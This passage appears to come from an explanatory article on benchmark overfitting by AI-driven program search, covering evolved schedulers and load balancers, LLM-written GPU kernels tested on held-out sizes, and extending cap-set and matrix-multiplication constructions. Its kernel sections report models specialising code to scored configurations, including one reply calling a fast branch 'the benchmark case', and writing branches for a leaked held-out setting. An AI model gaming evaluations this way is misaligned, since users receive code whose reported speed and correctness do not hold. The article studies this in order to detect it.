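Only six of the 49 involve worse answers, the kind of failure a packing rule has on new lists. Nearly three-quarters involve time or memory. Many evaluators don't measure these, and the scored workloads may be too small for them to matter. For three tasks, Zhou and colleagues worked out how memory use grows in the programs that AdaEvolve produced with Claude. In transaction scheduling, the human program's memory use grows in proportion to the number of transactions, while the evolved program's grows with the square of that number. The evaluator in *Let the Barbarians In* uses 500 transactions per trace. At 5,000, the human program would need ten times as much memory as at 500, and the evolved program a hundred times as much.

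The worst single program, with nine of the 49 weaknesses, was also a transaction scheduler, which AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5. The human program builds one schedule, trying a small fixed number of transactions at each position. The evolved program runs several kinds of search in turn and stores every partial schedule it evaluates. One stage limits the number of attempts, but the count resets after every improvement, so the limit applies only to consecutive failures. A database could spend seconds searching for a better order for transactions that take milliseconds to run.

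The weaknesses also varied by search system. AdaEvolve's programs had all four types, while Engram's had only time and correctness weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues note that Engram's transaction schedulers stayed closer to the human design, whereas AdaEvolve rewrote the whole algorithm.

### A crash in load balancing

Some language models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Popular experts become overloaded, so the operator runs extra copies (replicas) of them. A load balancer decides how many replicas each expert gets.

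The human-written program assigns one replica at a time. It finds the expert with the highest load per replica, gives it another, and recalculates. AdaEvolve, using Claude, evolved a faster program that assigns replicas in batches of 20. For each batch, it ranks the experts once by load per replica and gives one replica to each of the top 20.

Suppose there are 8 experts and 288 replicas. The program tries to select the 20 most loaded experts but gets a list of only 8. It then loops over 20 positions in the list and crashes at the ninth. The human program handles this workload. The setting is unusual, with an average of 36 replicas per expert, but the machine-discovered program needs at least 20 experts for a full batch, and its score does not reflect that requirement.

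The same shortcut can also produce worse answers without crashing. Suppose four experts have loads of 100, 10, 10 and 10, each with one replica, and there are four more replicas to assign, with a batch size of four for simplicity.

| | Replicas per expert | Highest load on one replica |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 20 |
| One batch of four | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 50 |

The first expert needs all four extra replicas, but a batch can give it only one. The evolved program scored 12% higher than the human program on the benchmark workloads, but Zhou and colleagues found that its balance fell further behind the human program's as they increased the number of experts or layers.

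### A complicated answer to model placement

In the model-placement task, Prism, a company runs many language models on a shared set of graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU needs spare memory to keep track of the requests it is handling. A GPU's pressure is the total demand for its models divided by the memory left over, and a placement scores well if the highest pressure on any GPU is low.

The 45-line human-written program sorts the models by demand and puts each on the GPU with the lowest current pressure. Zhou and colleagues examined two replacements, both written with Claude.

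OpenEvolve's version has 66 lines. For each GPU it considers, it checks all the others to calculate an imbalance penalty, so going from 8 GPUs to 64 multiplies its work by 64, compared with 8 for the human program. It also sorts the models by demand multiplied by size. This puts a model with demand 10 and size 1 after one with demand 2 and size 20, even though the small model affects the pressure more. On workloads with many small, busy models, this order can produce worse placements than the human program's.

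Engram's version has 456 lines. It tries several orders and several placement rules, and after each attempt it makes up to 25 passes over every pair of GPUs, looking for models to swap. The number of pairs grows from 28 with eight GPUs to 2,016 with 64. An operator has to place models again whenever demand shifts, and the old placement stays in use until the program finishes.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest that Engram's program can get stuck with a poor placement because it accepts only swaps that help immediately. But their automated search found no weakness in the quality of answers from any of Engram's programs, so the evidence of worse answers is stronger for OpenEvolve.

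*Let the Barbarians In* reports average Prism scores between 26.16 and 26.26 for all six combinations of search system and model, compared with 21.89 for the human program. ShinkaEvolve's programs averaged 385 lines and OpenEvolve's averaged 73, but the longer programs scored only about 0.1% higher. That difference is too small to show whether the extra 300 or so lines do anything useful, so the benchmark gives little reason to accept the added complexity.

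### Adding the search to the loop

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude. First they added a warning to the prompt, describing all four types and asking the model to avoid them. In a separate experiment, they ran AIChilles on every candidate for 100 rounds. If it found a weakness, they gave the candidate a score of −100 and gave the language model the failing workload as feedback.

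The table gives benchmark scores. For the programs evolved with a warning, it also lists the weaknesses that AIChilles still found. Higher scores are better except for cloud transfer, where the score is a cost.

| Task | Human | Evolved | Evolved with a warning | Evolved with AIChilles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 (time, memory) | 2,832 |
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 (time, quality) | 21.89 |
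| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 (time) | 0.153 |
| Table reordering | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 (correctness) | 0.712 |
| Cloud transfer | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 (correctness) | 627.1 |

Even with the warning, every program still had at least one weakness, and the scores for transaction scheduling and model placement fell. With AIChilles in the loop, it found no weaknesses in the final programs, but the gain over the human program fell from 49% to 3.9% for transaction scheduling and from 19% to zero for model placement.

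For load balancing, the gain rose instead, from 12% to 21%, so removing weaknesses doesn't always reduce performance. However, the table doesn't report variation between runs. *Let the Barbarians In* shows scores for this task varying by about 0.01 between runs of some systems, so luck could explain much of the difference between 0.141 and 0.153.

The clean result also needs some caution because AIChilles helped select these programs before judging them, so its workloads were no longer held-out instances. A candidate could survive because it had no weaknesses, or because it had the kind that 100 rounds of this search tend to miss. A different tool or a much longer search would be a better final test. AIChilles is only one way to feed hard inputs back into a search.

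The gains may have been lost because they depended on fragile programs. The penalty may also have been too strict, since it treats a slightly worse answer on one strange workload the same as a crash.

### Whether the worst case is a fair test

A scheduler designed for average load can be a clear improvement and still lose on some workloads. Almost any two heuristics would fail the AIChilles test against each other. For example, Best-Fit beats First-Fit on some lists and loses to it on others, so AIChilles could report a quality weakness whichever of the two was the evolved program. The human program can never fail because it is the baseline, so requiring a search to avoid every weakness strongly pushes it toward programs close to the human design.

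Zhou and colleagues didn't look for workloads on which the human programs do worse, so there is no such count to compare with the 49. They also didn't estimate how often the failing workloads would occur in practice. A program that is 20% better on 99% of workloads and 50% worse on the rest is still about 19% better on average.

Zhou and colleagues compared AIChilles with simpler methods, which gives a rough idea of how rare the quality failures are. Random sampling, two other conventional testing methods and a single language-model agent each had six hours to search the same ranges of workloads, and none found a workload that counted as a quality weakness. This is a success for AIChilles, as they say, but it also suggests that the evolved programs rarely give worse answers within those ranges. Such workloads may still be common in practice. For example, a company that hosts many small, busy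 models could hit the problem with OpenEvolve's placement program every day.

The objection is much weaker for crashes and for running out of memory, because a good average doesn't make up for a workload that takes the service down. The worst case also matters more when outsiders can choose the inputs, since a customer who discovers a slow case can submit it repeatedly. The objection applies partly to slow running times. A placement program that takes 20 milliseconds where the old one took 1 is 20 times slower, but that is harmless if it runs once a minute. A fixed time limit based on how the operator uses the program would be a fairer test than a multiple of the human program's time.

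Restricting what the search can change can also limit how badly the resulting rule fails. AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run the job, so it can't make an invalid placement, and scoring each machine takes only a few arithmetic operations. The printed formula does divide by *c*, so it would fail on a job that requested no CPU, but Google's jobs presumably always request some.

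Whether a worst-case test is fair depends on what the developers claim. AIChilles takes its ranges from a language model's reading of the code, and the developers may never have meant their program to cover all of them. If they claim only that the load balancer works for models with at least 20 experts, the crash with 8 experts doesn't count against it. But nobody knew the claim needed that limit until someone found the crash.

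## Checking fast code for dependence on the benchmark's sizes

The load balancer that crashed with fewer than 20 experts had an unrequested minimum size built into it. GPU programs are especially prone to such size assumptions, because the fastest code for one input size is often a poor choice for another.

A GPU kernel is a function that a GPU runs in thousands of parallel threads. Threads work in groups that share a small, fast scratch memory, and each thread keeps its working values in a limited number of registers, which are faster still. Writing a kernel involves choosing how many threads go in a group, how much data they load at once and how large a tile of the problem each group handles. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) points out that the best choices depend on the dimensions of the data, so fast kernels usually fix those dimensions in advance. Kernels can also depend on other parameters.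 For example, a kernel for modular arithmetic can use shortcuts that work for one modulus but give wrong answers for another. Size also affects whether a kernel's speed is limited by arithmetic (compute-bound) or by moving data to and from memory (bandwidth-bound).

### Two suites of kernel tasks

*Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced ten scientific-computing tasks for Apple's GPUs, including heat flow, gravity between many bodies and Fourier transforms. Gallego's later paper, *Gaming Without an Attacker*, added Metal-ZK, a suite of 12 cryptographic tasks in which every bit of the output must be correct. Each task has a working kernel to start from, three scored configurations and one held-out configuration. A configuration is an input size plus any other parameters, such as the modulus.

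The search keeps the better of two programs:

1. A language model (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) sees the task, its last attempt with the results, and the best kernel so far. It writes a new kernel.
2. The evaluator runs the new kernel on the three scored configurations and checks the output.
3. For each configuration, the evaluator divides the kernel's speed by the most the hardware could sustain. The score is the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any output is wrong.
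4. The new kernel replaces the best one only if it scores higher.
5. After 10 to 25 rounds, the evaluator runs the final kernel on the held-out configuration.

No prompt asked a model to exploit the benchmark, and the task descriptions required kernels to work for whatever parameters they received.

Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, meaning a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the scored configurations. On the held-out configuration, 37 of these kernels were still correct and at least 5% faster, and 16 (30%) were not. In some cases the full speedup carried over. For example, Opus made an elliptic-curve kernel 2.70 times faster on the scored curve and 2.71 times faster on a different one. The speedup carried over because the kernel reads the modulus from its input and uses no shortcuts specific to one curve.

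The table sorts the failures by cause and adds four suspicious passes. Speeds are multiples of the starting kernel's speed.

| Cause | Cases | Example | Scored | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the scored configurations | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Wrong results from code that never ran in the search | 2 | Random sampler, Opus | 10.6 | wrong |
| Strategy fitted to the scored data or sizes | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 |
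| No room for a gain | 2 | Wave equation, Opus | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Branch written for a disclosed test | 4 (all passed) | Kyber transform, GPT-5.5 | 3.92 | 4.08 |

### A fast branch for the scored sizes

A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method transforms a line of *N* points in log₂ *N* stages, while the direct method computes each output from all *N* inputs. The task was to transform cubes of data, with sides of 32, 64 and 128 points for scoring and 256 for the held-out test.

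GPT-5.5's kernel has a hand-written routine for each of the three scored lengths and uses the direct method for any other length. At 256 points, the direct method takes 256 multiplications per output and the fast method takes eight stages, so the direct method does about 32 times as much arithmetic. The kernel appeared almost three times faster than the original on the scored lengths, but at 256 points it ran at less than a quarter of the original's speed.

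Code can branch on input size and still run fast at a held-out size. On the random-sampling task, GPT-5.5 wrote special versions for dimensions 8, 16, 24 and 32, and a general version for everything else. At the held-out dimension, 24, the kernel ran 18.6 times faster than the original. The Fourier kernel also branched on size, but it failed because its general version was slow and no scored configuration ran it. If the model had kept the original code for other lengths, users could have had the speedup at three sizes without the slowdown at 256.

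### Wrong results on a path that never ran

Opus also wrote special versions of the random sampler for dimensions 8, 16 and 32, but it sent all other dimensions to the version for 32. At dimension 24, that version processes 32 numbers per sample when only 24 exist. It runs without crashing but returns samples whose covariance is about ten standard deviations from the correct value. A user who had seen only the scored results would have no reason to suspect the samples.

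Gemini made a much smaller mistake in a cryptographic lookup task. Its kernel has separate code for two prime fields (number systems with arithmetic done modulo a prime), but the scored configurations use only one. The code for the other field, which was held out, contains a constant of about 9.2 billion that is too large by 5. The kernel was 36.5 times faster on the scored configurations but gave wrong answers on the held-out field. GPT-5.5 wrote the constant correctly, and its kernel was 27.2 times faster on the held-out field.

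### A strategy fitted to uniform data

In another cryptographic task, the kernel adds many curve points into buckets, and a random number determines each point's bucket. In the scoring data, the points spread evenly across the buckets. The held-out data followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few values are very common, so a single bucket received about 38% of the points.

Gemini's kernel assigns each bucket to one thread, which adds that bucket's points one after another. This is efficient when the buckets hold similar numbers of points. On the held-out data, most threads sat idle while one worked through the largest bucket, and the gain fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus instead used a shared list, sized for the number of points expected if they were spread evenly, with a slow fallback for overflow. Its gain fell from 8.36 to 1.18.

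Opus's kernel counts as one of the 37 successes because 1.18 is above the 5% threshold. The 30% figure therefore leaves out some large losses.

### Dependence without a visible branch

Some kernels depend on the scored configurations even though their code never checks which one is running. The clearest case is a task that multiplies 128-bit values without carries, an operation Apple's GPUs have no instruction for. Opus sped up the routine that handles 64-bit pieces by giving each thread its own 16-entry lookup table.

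On the scored configurations, the compiled kernel had three copies of this routine per thread and ran 2.10 times faster than the original. The held-out configuration multiplies 256-bit values, which takes 15 copies, so the tables no longer fit in the registers and the GPU must repeatedly move their contents to and from slower memory. The kernel still gave correct answers, but it ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

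Searching the code for conditions such as "if the size is 128" would find nothing here. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't help either, because it contains no reference to the 256-bit mode in any of the ten rounds. Gemini and GPT-5.5 built the same routine without a large table, and their kernels gained slightly more on the held-out configuration than on the scored ones.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* found a second case when it repeated one of Opus's runs. The task, which computes one round of a cryptographic proof, had degree 2 in every scored configuration and degree 3 in the held-out one, which also used a different prime field. In the original run, Opus wrote a fast branch for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its reply. The kernel ran at 8.14 times the original speed on the scored configurations and about 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out one.

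In the repeat, the kernel had no branch for the degree, but its held-out speed was again 0.89. This time Opus had optimised multiplication in the scored field but not in the other. Testing the two changes separately confirmed that the field was responsible. Deleting the degree-2 branch from the first kernel might therefore not have fixed its held-out speed.

### Failures that were harmless

In two of the 16 failures, the kernel had almost no room to improve. Opus made a wave-equation kernel 1.26 times faster, mostly on a small grid where arithmetic was the bottleneck. On the held-out grid, both the old and new kernels already ran at 97% of the speed that memory allows, so no kernel could have shown a 5% gain. The other case, a number-theoretic transform by Gemini, is similar. Without these two, the failure rate is 14 of 53, or 26%.

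A user can safely adopt a kernel that is faster at small sizes and no slower at large ones, but can safely adopt the Fourier kernel only if every transform has one of three sizes.

### Removing the disclosed configuration

Three of the Metal-ZK task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. The description of the Kyber task, which is to compute a transform used in encryption, gave the modulus as "3329 or 8380417". Only 3329 was scored, and 8380417 was held out. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each, so its held-out result of 4.08 came from code written for the held-out modulus. Three other kernels, on the other two tasks, similarly had code written for the held-out configuration.

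*Gaming Without an Attacker* tested the effect of disclosing the held-out configuration. All three models attempted the three tasks again, once with the original description and once with that configuration removed from it, with everything else kept the same.

With the disclosure, four of the nine kernels had a branch dedicated to the held-out configuration. Without it, none of those four model-and-task pairs produced such a branch, but a new one appeared on a hashing task. GPT-5.5 had written optimised code for each of a range of hash lengths, which happened to include the held-out 32 bytes, a standard length. That kernel was 20.8 times faster on the held-out configuration.

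The disclosure had little effect on how many kernels passed (seven of nine with it, eight of nine without). On the hashing tasks, the held-out configuration uses the same core computation as the scored ones, so kernels without a dedicated branch still did well. The four suspicious passes therefore can't all be counted as hidden failures.

The paper concludes that on the Kyber task, where the modulus changes the arithmetic, removing the disclosure exposed a real failure. GPT-5.5's held-out result fell from 2.31 to 0.68. But the other two models' results moved in the opposite direction, and the original runs, which also had the disclosure, were different again:

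| Held-out speed on Kyber | Original run, disclosed | New run, disclosed | New run, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.21 | wrong | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Two kernels passed in the original run and failed in the new one under the same conditions. With that much variation, GPT-5.5's drop could easily be chance. The experiment gives good evidence that disclosure causes models to write dedicated branches, but little evidence of how much those branches inflate the results.

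### How reliable the 30% is

All the kernels ran on one Apple M1 Pro chip, with one run for each combination of task and model. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from roughly 20% to 44%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the three models shared the same tasks and held-out configurations.

Comparisons between models are even weaker. Gemini had none of the seven failures in the first suite, and Gallego called it the most robust of the three models, but it had four of the nine failures in the second suite.

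Timing noise also affects the count. On the heat-flow task, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 beat the starting kernel, so the held-out comparison timed that kernel against itself, and measured it at 0.86 and 0.82 times its own speed. Noise of this size could explain some of the five Metal-Sci failures with held-out speeds between 0.88 and 1.01, but it can't explain a speed of 0.23. The Metal-ZK results are probably steadier, since repeated measurements on three of its compute-bound tasks varied by less than 1%.

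Language models also graded the failures. One classified them by reading the code and logs, and a second, without access to the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Their six disagreements included the 0.34 case, which the second model grouped with the fitted strategies, and two of the small slowdowns, which it attributed to noise.

Neither suite tested how the number of rounds affects the failure rate. More rounds might raise it by giving the search more chances to specialise, or lower it by leaving time to find better general methods.

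### Results on other hardware

The largest test on unseen input shapes comes from AMD. In *AgentKernelArena*, Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 196 tasks on an MI300X, a data-centre GPU. The agents could see several input configurations while they worked. The researchers then tested the agents' code on eight new configurations per task, including prime-number sizes and very long, thin arrays. They ran each of eight agent-model combinations three times. The last column gives the range across those combinations, excluding tasks where the original code also failed.

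| Task | Number of tasks | Still correct on new configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel in HIP, AMD's GPU language | 24 | 93.6% to 100% |
| Speed up a kernel in Triton, a higher-level language | 148 | 90.9% to 99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from ordinary PyTorch code | 24 | 59.7% to 90.3% |

Kernels written from scratch did much worse, often because the agent had fixed a limit based on the sizes it could see. One kernel was 9.6 times faster than the original on the visible sizes, but it reserved memory for only 32 rows and stopped with an error when it received 64. In another case, a rewritten Triton kernel failed less noticeably. It ran normally on a new shape but returned numbers that were off by as much as 4.70.

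These results fit Gallego's better than they first appear to. Every task in the Apple suites started from a working kernel, and only two of the 53 wins (4%) gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration, which is within the range for AMD's first two kinds of task. Most of the other Apple failures were losses of speed. On AMD's hardware, the kernels that stayed correct mostly kept their speed too, and the average speedup on Triton tasks changed by less than 10%. But the agents were asked for only about three versions of each kernel, so there was much less selection than in a search of ten or more rounds.

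In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a longer search on Nvidia's H100 and measured speed at only one configuration. They then timed three kernels on new shapes. The two for simple neural-network layers lost speed, while the one for a more complex block of layers kept its advantage. Three kernels are too few to tell whether complexity explains the difference.

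A fault may show up only at some test sizes. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical language-model mistakes in ten kernels. One computes a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. GPUs process such lists in blocks, and the kernel fills the unused places in a block with 0 instead of minus infinity. If a block of four holds three values of 0, each should get a probability of 1/3, but the kernel counts the filler as a fourth value and gives each 1/4. A list that fills the block needs no filler, so the error doesn't occur. The kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes such as 256 and failed six of ten at awkward sizes such as 3.

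Each kernel got the same verdict on five Nvidia GPUs, so the sizes matter more than the chip for errors of this kind. Because Sarkar planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often models make them.

Models don't always specialise when they know the size. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had models write kernels for ten input sizes without a search loop. Neither the share of correct kernels nor the tuning changed much with the size. For matrix multiplication, three tile settings accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Naming a size in the prompt therefore isn't enough to produce size-specific code, which suggests that repeated scoring on the same sizes causes much of the specialisation.

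### Whether size-specific code should count as a fault

*KernelBench-Verified* argues against testing kernels on shapes outside the benchmark. It holds that hand-written kernels beat general libraries mainly because they are specialised for a shape, so a test on new shapes would measure robustness and penalise good optimisation. Lange and colleagues found some evidence that specialisation helps, since telling the model the input shape sometimes led to faster kernels.

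The argument is sound for someone who will only run one shape, as many companies do when they serve a single language model with fixed dimensions. Even then, some dimensions usually vary, such as the number of requests in a batch. The argument doesn't apply to the Apple kernels, because their task descriptions asked for code that handles any parameters. AMD's practice goes against the argument, since its *What is AgentKernelArena?* lists re-testing on unseen shapes as a standard feature of the benchmark.

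A developer can also make a kernel that supports only certain sizes safe by having it reject all others. Opus's sampler would have been useful for the sizes it supports if it had stopped with an error at dimension 24. Instead, it accepts the input and returns wrong samples.

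## Checking whether a construction extends beyond its dimension

Opus's random sampler ran in dimension 24 and returned wrong samples, because its code suited only the dimensions used for scoring. A program that outputs mathematical constructions can fail in the same way. In mathematics, however, a proof can sometimes settle every size at once, so the evidence a result needs depends on which of three claims someone makes for it:

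| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An object exists at one size | A cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8 | A computer check of that object |
| A program works at certain sizes | A program outputs a valid tiling for every *n* up to 100 | A check of its output at each of those sizes |
| A statement holds at all sizes | The program's tiling is valid for every *n* | A proof |

FunSearch's cap set supports a claim about dimension 8 only. The evolved function takes the dimension as an input, so it would also run in dimension 9, but it ranks vectors partly by comparing three specific pairs of coordinates. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified it by hand into a construction that works only in dimension 8.

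### Small cases that mislead

When straight chords join every pair of *n* points on a circle, and no three chords cross at the same spot, they cut the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for *n* = 1 to 5. Six points give 31 regions, not the 32 predicted by the obvious formula, 2^(*n*−1).

To see why, draw the chords one at a time. Each new chord adds one region, plus another for every chord it crosses. There is one chord for each pair of points and one crossing for each set of four points, so the total is

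*1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* points from *n*.

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 | 256 |
| 2^(*n*−1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 512 |

A program that returned 2^(*n*−1) would get a perfect score on the first five sizes. The error margins for packing rules do not apply here, because the sizes 1 to 5 are not a random sample of all whole numbers.

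A finite check can still prove a formula if someone has already ruled out most of the alternatives. Suppose you know that the number of regions is a polynomial in *n* of degree at most 4. Only one such polynomial passes through 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and its next value is 31. Given the degree bound, those five values prove the formula, even though they had earlier suggested a wrong one.

### Extending a cap set by products

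Some results at a single size extend to larger ones. For cap sets, the simplest method is to take the product of two cap sets *A* and *B*, which consists of each vector of *A* followed by each vector of *B*. Three vectors lie on a line exactly when they are distinct and add up to zero in every coordinate, modulo 3. If three vectors in the product add up to zero, so do their *A* parts, which must then be identical because *A* contains no lines. The same is true of their *B* parts, so all three vectors are identical and the product is a cap set.

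FunSearch's set therefore gives 512² vectors in dimension 16, 512³ in dimension 24, and so on. On average, each extra dimension multiplies the size by 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. The previous record in dimension 8, 496 vectors, gives only 2.172.

A much older cap set, in dimension 6, extends to high dimensions better than FunSearch's set in dimension 8. It has 112 vectors, the most possible in that dimension, and 112^(1/6) is about 2.196. In dimension 24, combining four copies of it gives 157 million vectors, while combining three copies of FunSearch's set gives 134 million. FunSearch's record in dimension 8 therefore didn't improve what mathematicians could already prove about high dimensions.

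Davis describes a similar outcome for another FunSearch problem, the Shannon capacity of cycle graphs, which measures how much information a noisy channel can carry without error. For cycles with 9 and 11 points, FunSearch found larger sets than anyone had before, but apparently none of them improved the estimate of the capacity.

Products also don't work for every kind of object. In a Sidon set, no two different pairs of elements have the same sum. The set {0, 1} is a Sidon set, since its pairs add up to 0, 1 and 2. But the product of {0, 1} with itself isn't, because (0, 0) + (1, 1) equals (0, 1) + (1, 0). Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, use Sidon sets to show where their method stops applying.

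Their main result is that products of a single cap set never give the best possible growth rate. From any cap set of size *a* in dimension *n*, they build one of size *r* × *a*^(2*r*−2) in dimension 2*nr*, for any whole number *r*. This beats plain products once *r* exceeds *a*². For FunSearch's set, that first happens in dimension 4,194,320. The method would change the record growth rate at the time, about 2.2203, only in the 452nd decimal place.

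### Admissible sets and the current record

FunSearch did improve the growth rate, but with a different object called an admissible set, which is a recipe for combining small cap sets more efficiently than products do. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that this result also rests on a single finite object, which yields a family of cap sets in higher dimensions.

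The recipe works as follows:

1. Start with three cap sets in dimension 6: *S*₀ with 12 vectors, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ with 112 each. They are compatible in the sense that one vector from each never add up to zero, and neither do two from *S*₀ and one from either of the others.
2. Write a list of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. They must all have the same number of nonzero entries, but each in a different set of positions.
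3. Turn each vector in the list into a product by replacing every 0 with *S*₀, every 1 with *S*₁ and every 2 with *S*₂.
4. Combine all the products into one set.

The combined set is a cap set if every three vectors in the list have a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. At that position, the three pieces can't add up to zero. The rule in step 2 covers the case where two of the three points come from the same product.

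One example uses ten vectors of length 10. The first is a 0 followed by nine 2s, the second is 1, 0 and then eight 2s, and so on, up to nine 1s and a 0. For any three of these vectors, at the position where the middle one has its 0, the earlier vector has a 2 and the later one has a 1, so the list is admissible. Each vector gives 12 × 112⁹ points, and the ten together give 120 × 112⁹. A plain product of ten 112-vector sets has 112 × 112⁹ points, so the recipe adds 7% in dimension 60 and raises the growth rate from 2.196 to 2.198.

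Larger admissible sets, applied in several stages, give better rates. In the table, I(*n*, *w*) is a full-size admissible set, which contains one vector of length *n* for every choice of *w* nonzero positions.

| Growth rate | Year | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2173 | 2004 | I(10, 5) |
| 2.2180 | 2022 | I(11, 7), found with a logic solver |
| 2.2184 | 2023 | I(12, 7), found by FunSearch |
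| 2.2194 | 2023 | I(15, 10), found by FunSearch |
| 2.2202 | 2023 | A partial set of length 24, found by FunSearch |
| 2.2203 | 2025 | Longer vectors, found by *X-evolve* |
| 2.2292 | 2026 | A layered construction by Lu |

FunSearch's last two results came from the search restricted to symmetric sets. The partial set has 237,984 vectors out of a possible 346,104.

With this approach, the growth rate from these three sets can't exceed 124^(1/6), or about 2.233, as *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) notes. A list of length *m* with *w* nonzero entries per vector has at most *C(m, w)* vectors, each giving 112^*w* × 12^(*m*−*w*) points. Summing over every *w* gives (112 + 12)^*m*, so no single *w* can give more than 124^*m* points in dimension 6*m*. According to the paper, computer searches for admissible sets were unlikely to raise the lower bound much.

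*A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, November 2026) sets the current record with a different method, proving that the growth rate is above 2.2292. Its building blocks have seven dimensions and, unlike the three sets above, may contain lines, but a system of marked positions ensures that the finished set has none. The proof again depends on finite objects, including a family of 352 subsets of a 14-element set, and finishes with a computer enumeration in exact whole numbers. The best upper bound is still much higher, at about 2.755.

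### A family built around FunSearch's cap set

People have also found a family that contains FunSearch's 512 vectors. *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) describes a "reflection lift" that turns one cap set into a larger one with two more dimensions. It applies to any cap set that stays the same when you reverse the signs of two chosen coordinates (modulo 3, this swaps 1 and 2). The lift replaces those two coordinates with four and copies each slice of the set to eight new positions. If the original set has *s* vectors, of which *c* have zeros in both chosen coordinates, the new set has 4(*s* + *c*).

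| Starting set | *s* | *c* | Lifted set | Best known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical set, dimension 6 | 112 | 16 | 512 in dimension 8 | 512 (FunSearch) |
| Classical set, dimension 7 | 236 | 40 | 1,104 in dimension 9 | 1,082 |
| The 1,104 vectors, dimension 9 | 1,104 | 160 | 5,056 in dimension 11 | 5,504 |

The first lifted set is the same as FunSearch's, up to a change of coordinates. The second was a new record. The third is a valid cap set, but it has fewer vectors than one mathematicians already knew.

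Further lifts would do even worse by comparison. After *k* lifts, the set has 4^*k* × (*s* + *kc*) vectors, so adding two dimensions eventually multiplies its size by little more than 4. The growth rate per dimension falls towards 2, which is no better than taking every vector of 0s and 1s. Holden's proof guarantees that the lifted sets contain no lines, but not that they are large. Holden set a record of 5,744 in dimension 11 with a different construction, which substitutes three sets of vectors for the values of a single coordinate.

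### Extending matrix multiplication by recursion

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the standard way takes 64 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers, and recursion extends it to larger matrices. For example, a 16×16 matrix can be divided into a 4×4 grid of 4×4 blocks. The scheme then uses 48 block multiplications, each of which takes 48 ordinary ones. For *n*×*n* matrices with *n* = 4^*k*, the total is 48^*k*, or about *n*^2.79. The exponent is 3 for the standard method and 2.81 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications.

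Recursion works only if the scheme never reverses the order of a multiplication, because *ab* and *ba* are usually different when *a* and *b* are matrices. For example, the identity

*a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₂b₁*

holds for numbers and is useful in some multiplication methods. But expanding the right-hand side gives *b₂a₂* where the left has *a₂b₂*, so the identity fails for blocks. A scheme built on it could pass every test on 4×4 matrices of numbers and still be useless for recursion.

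Matrices whose size isn't a power of 4 need padding with zeros. This doesn't affect the exponent, but it can make the method much slower at a particular size. A 65×65 matrix would need padding to 256×256, which takes 48⁴ (about 5.3 million) multiplications, compared with about 275,000 for the standard method. A practical program would stop the recursion early or pad less.

The number of additions matters too. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives a version that takes about 7*n*^2.79 operations in total, compared with about 2*n*³ for the standard method. Going by these leading terms alone, the new version uses fewer operations only when *n* is above roughly 420.

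The 48-multiplication scheme was never close to the best exponent. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177. In October, OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, and in November it released a 111-page preprint arguing that the exponent is exactly 9/4. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), a computer has checked only part of that argument.

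A theorem about large sizes may give nothing useful at any particular size. OpenAI's October proof shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct them, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm with the same exponent by applying one fixed identity recursively.

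### The number system

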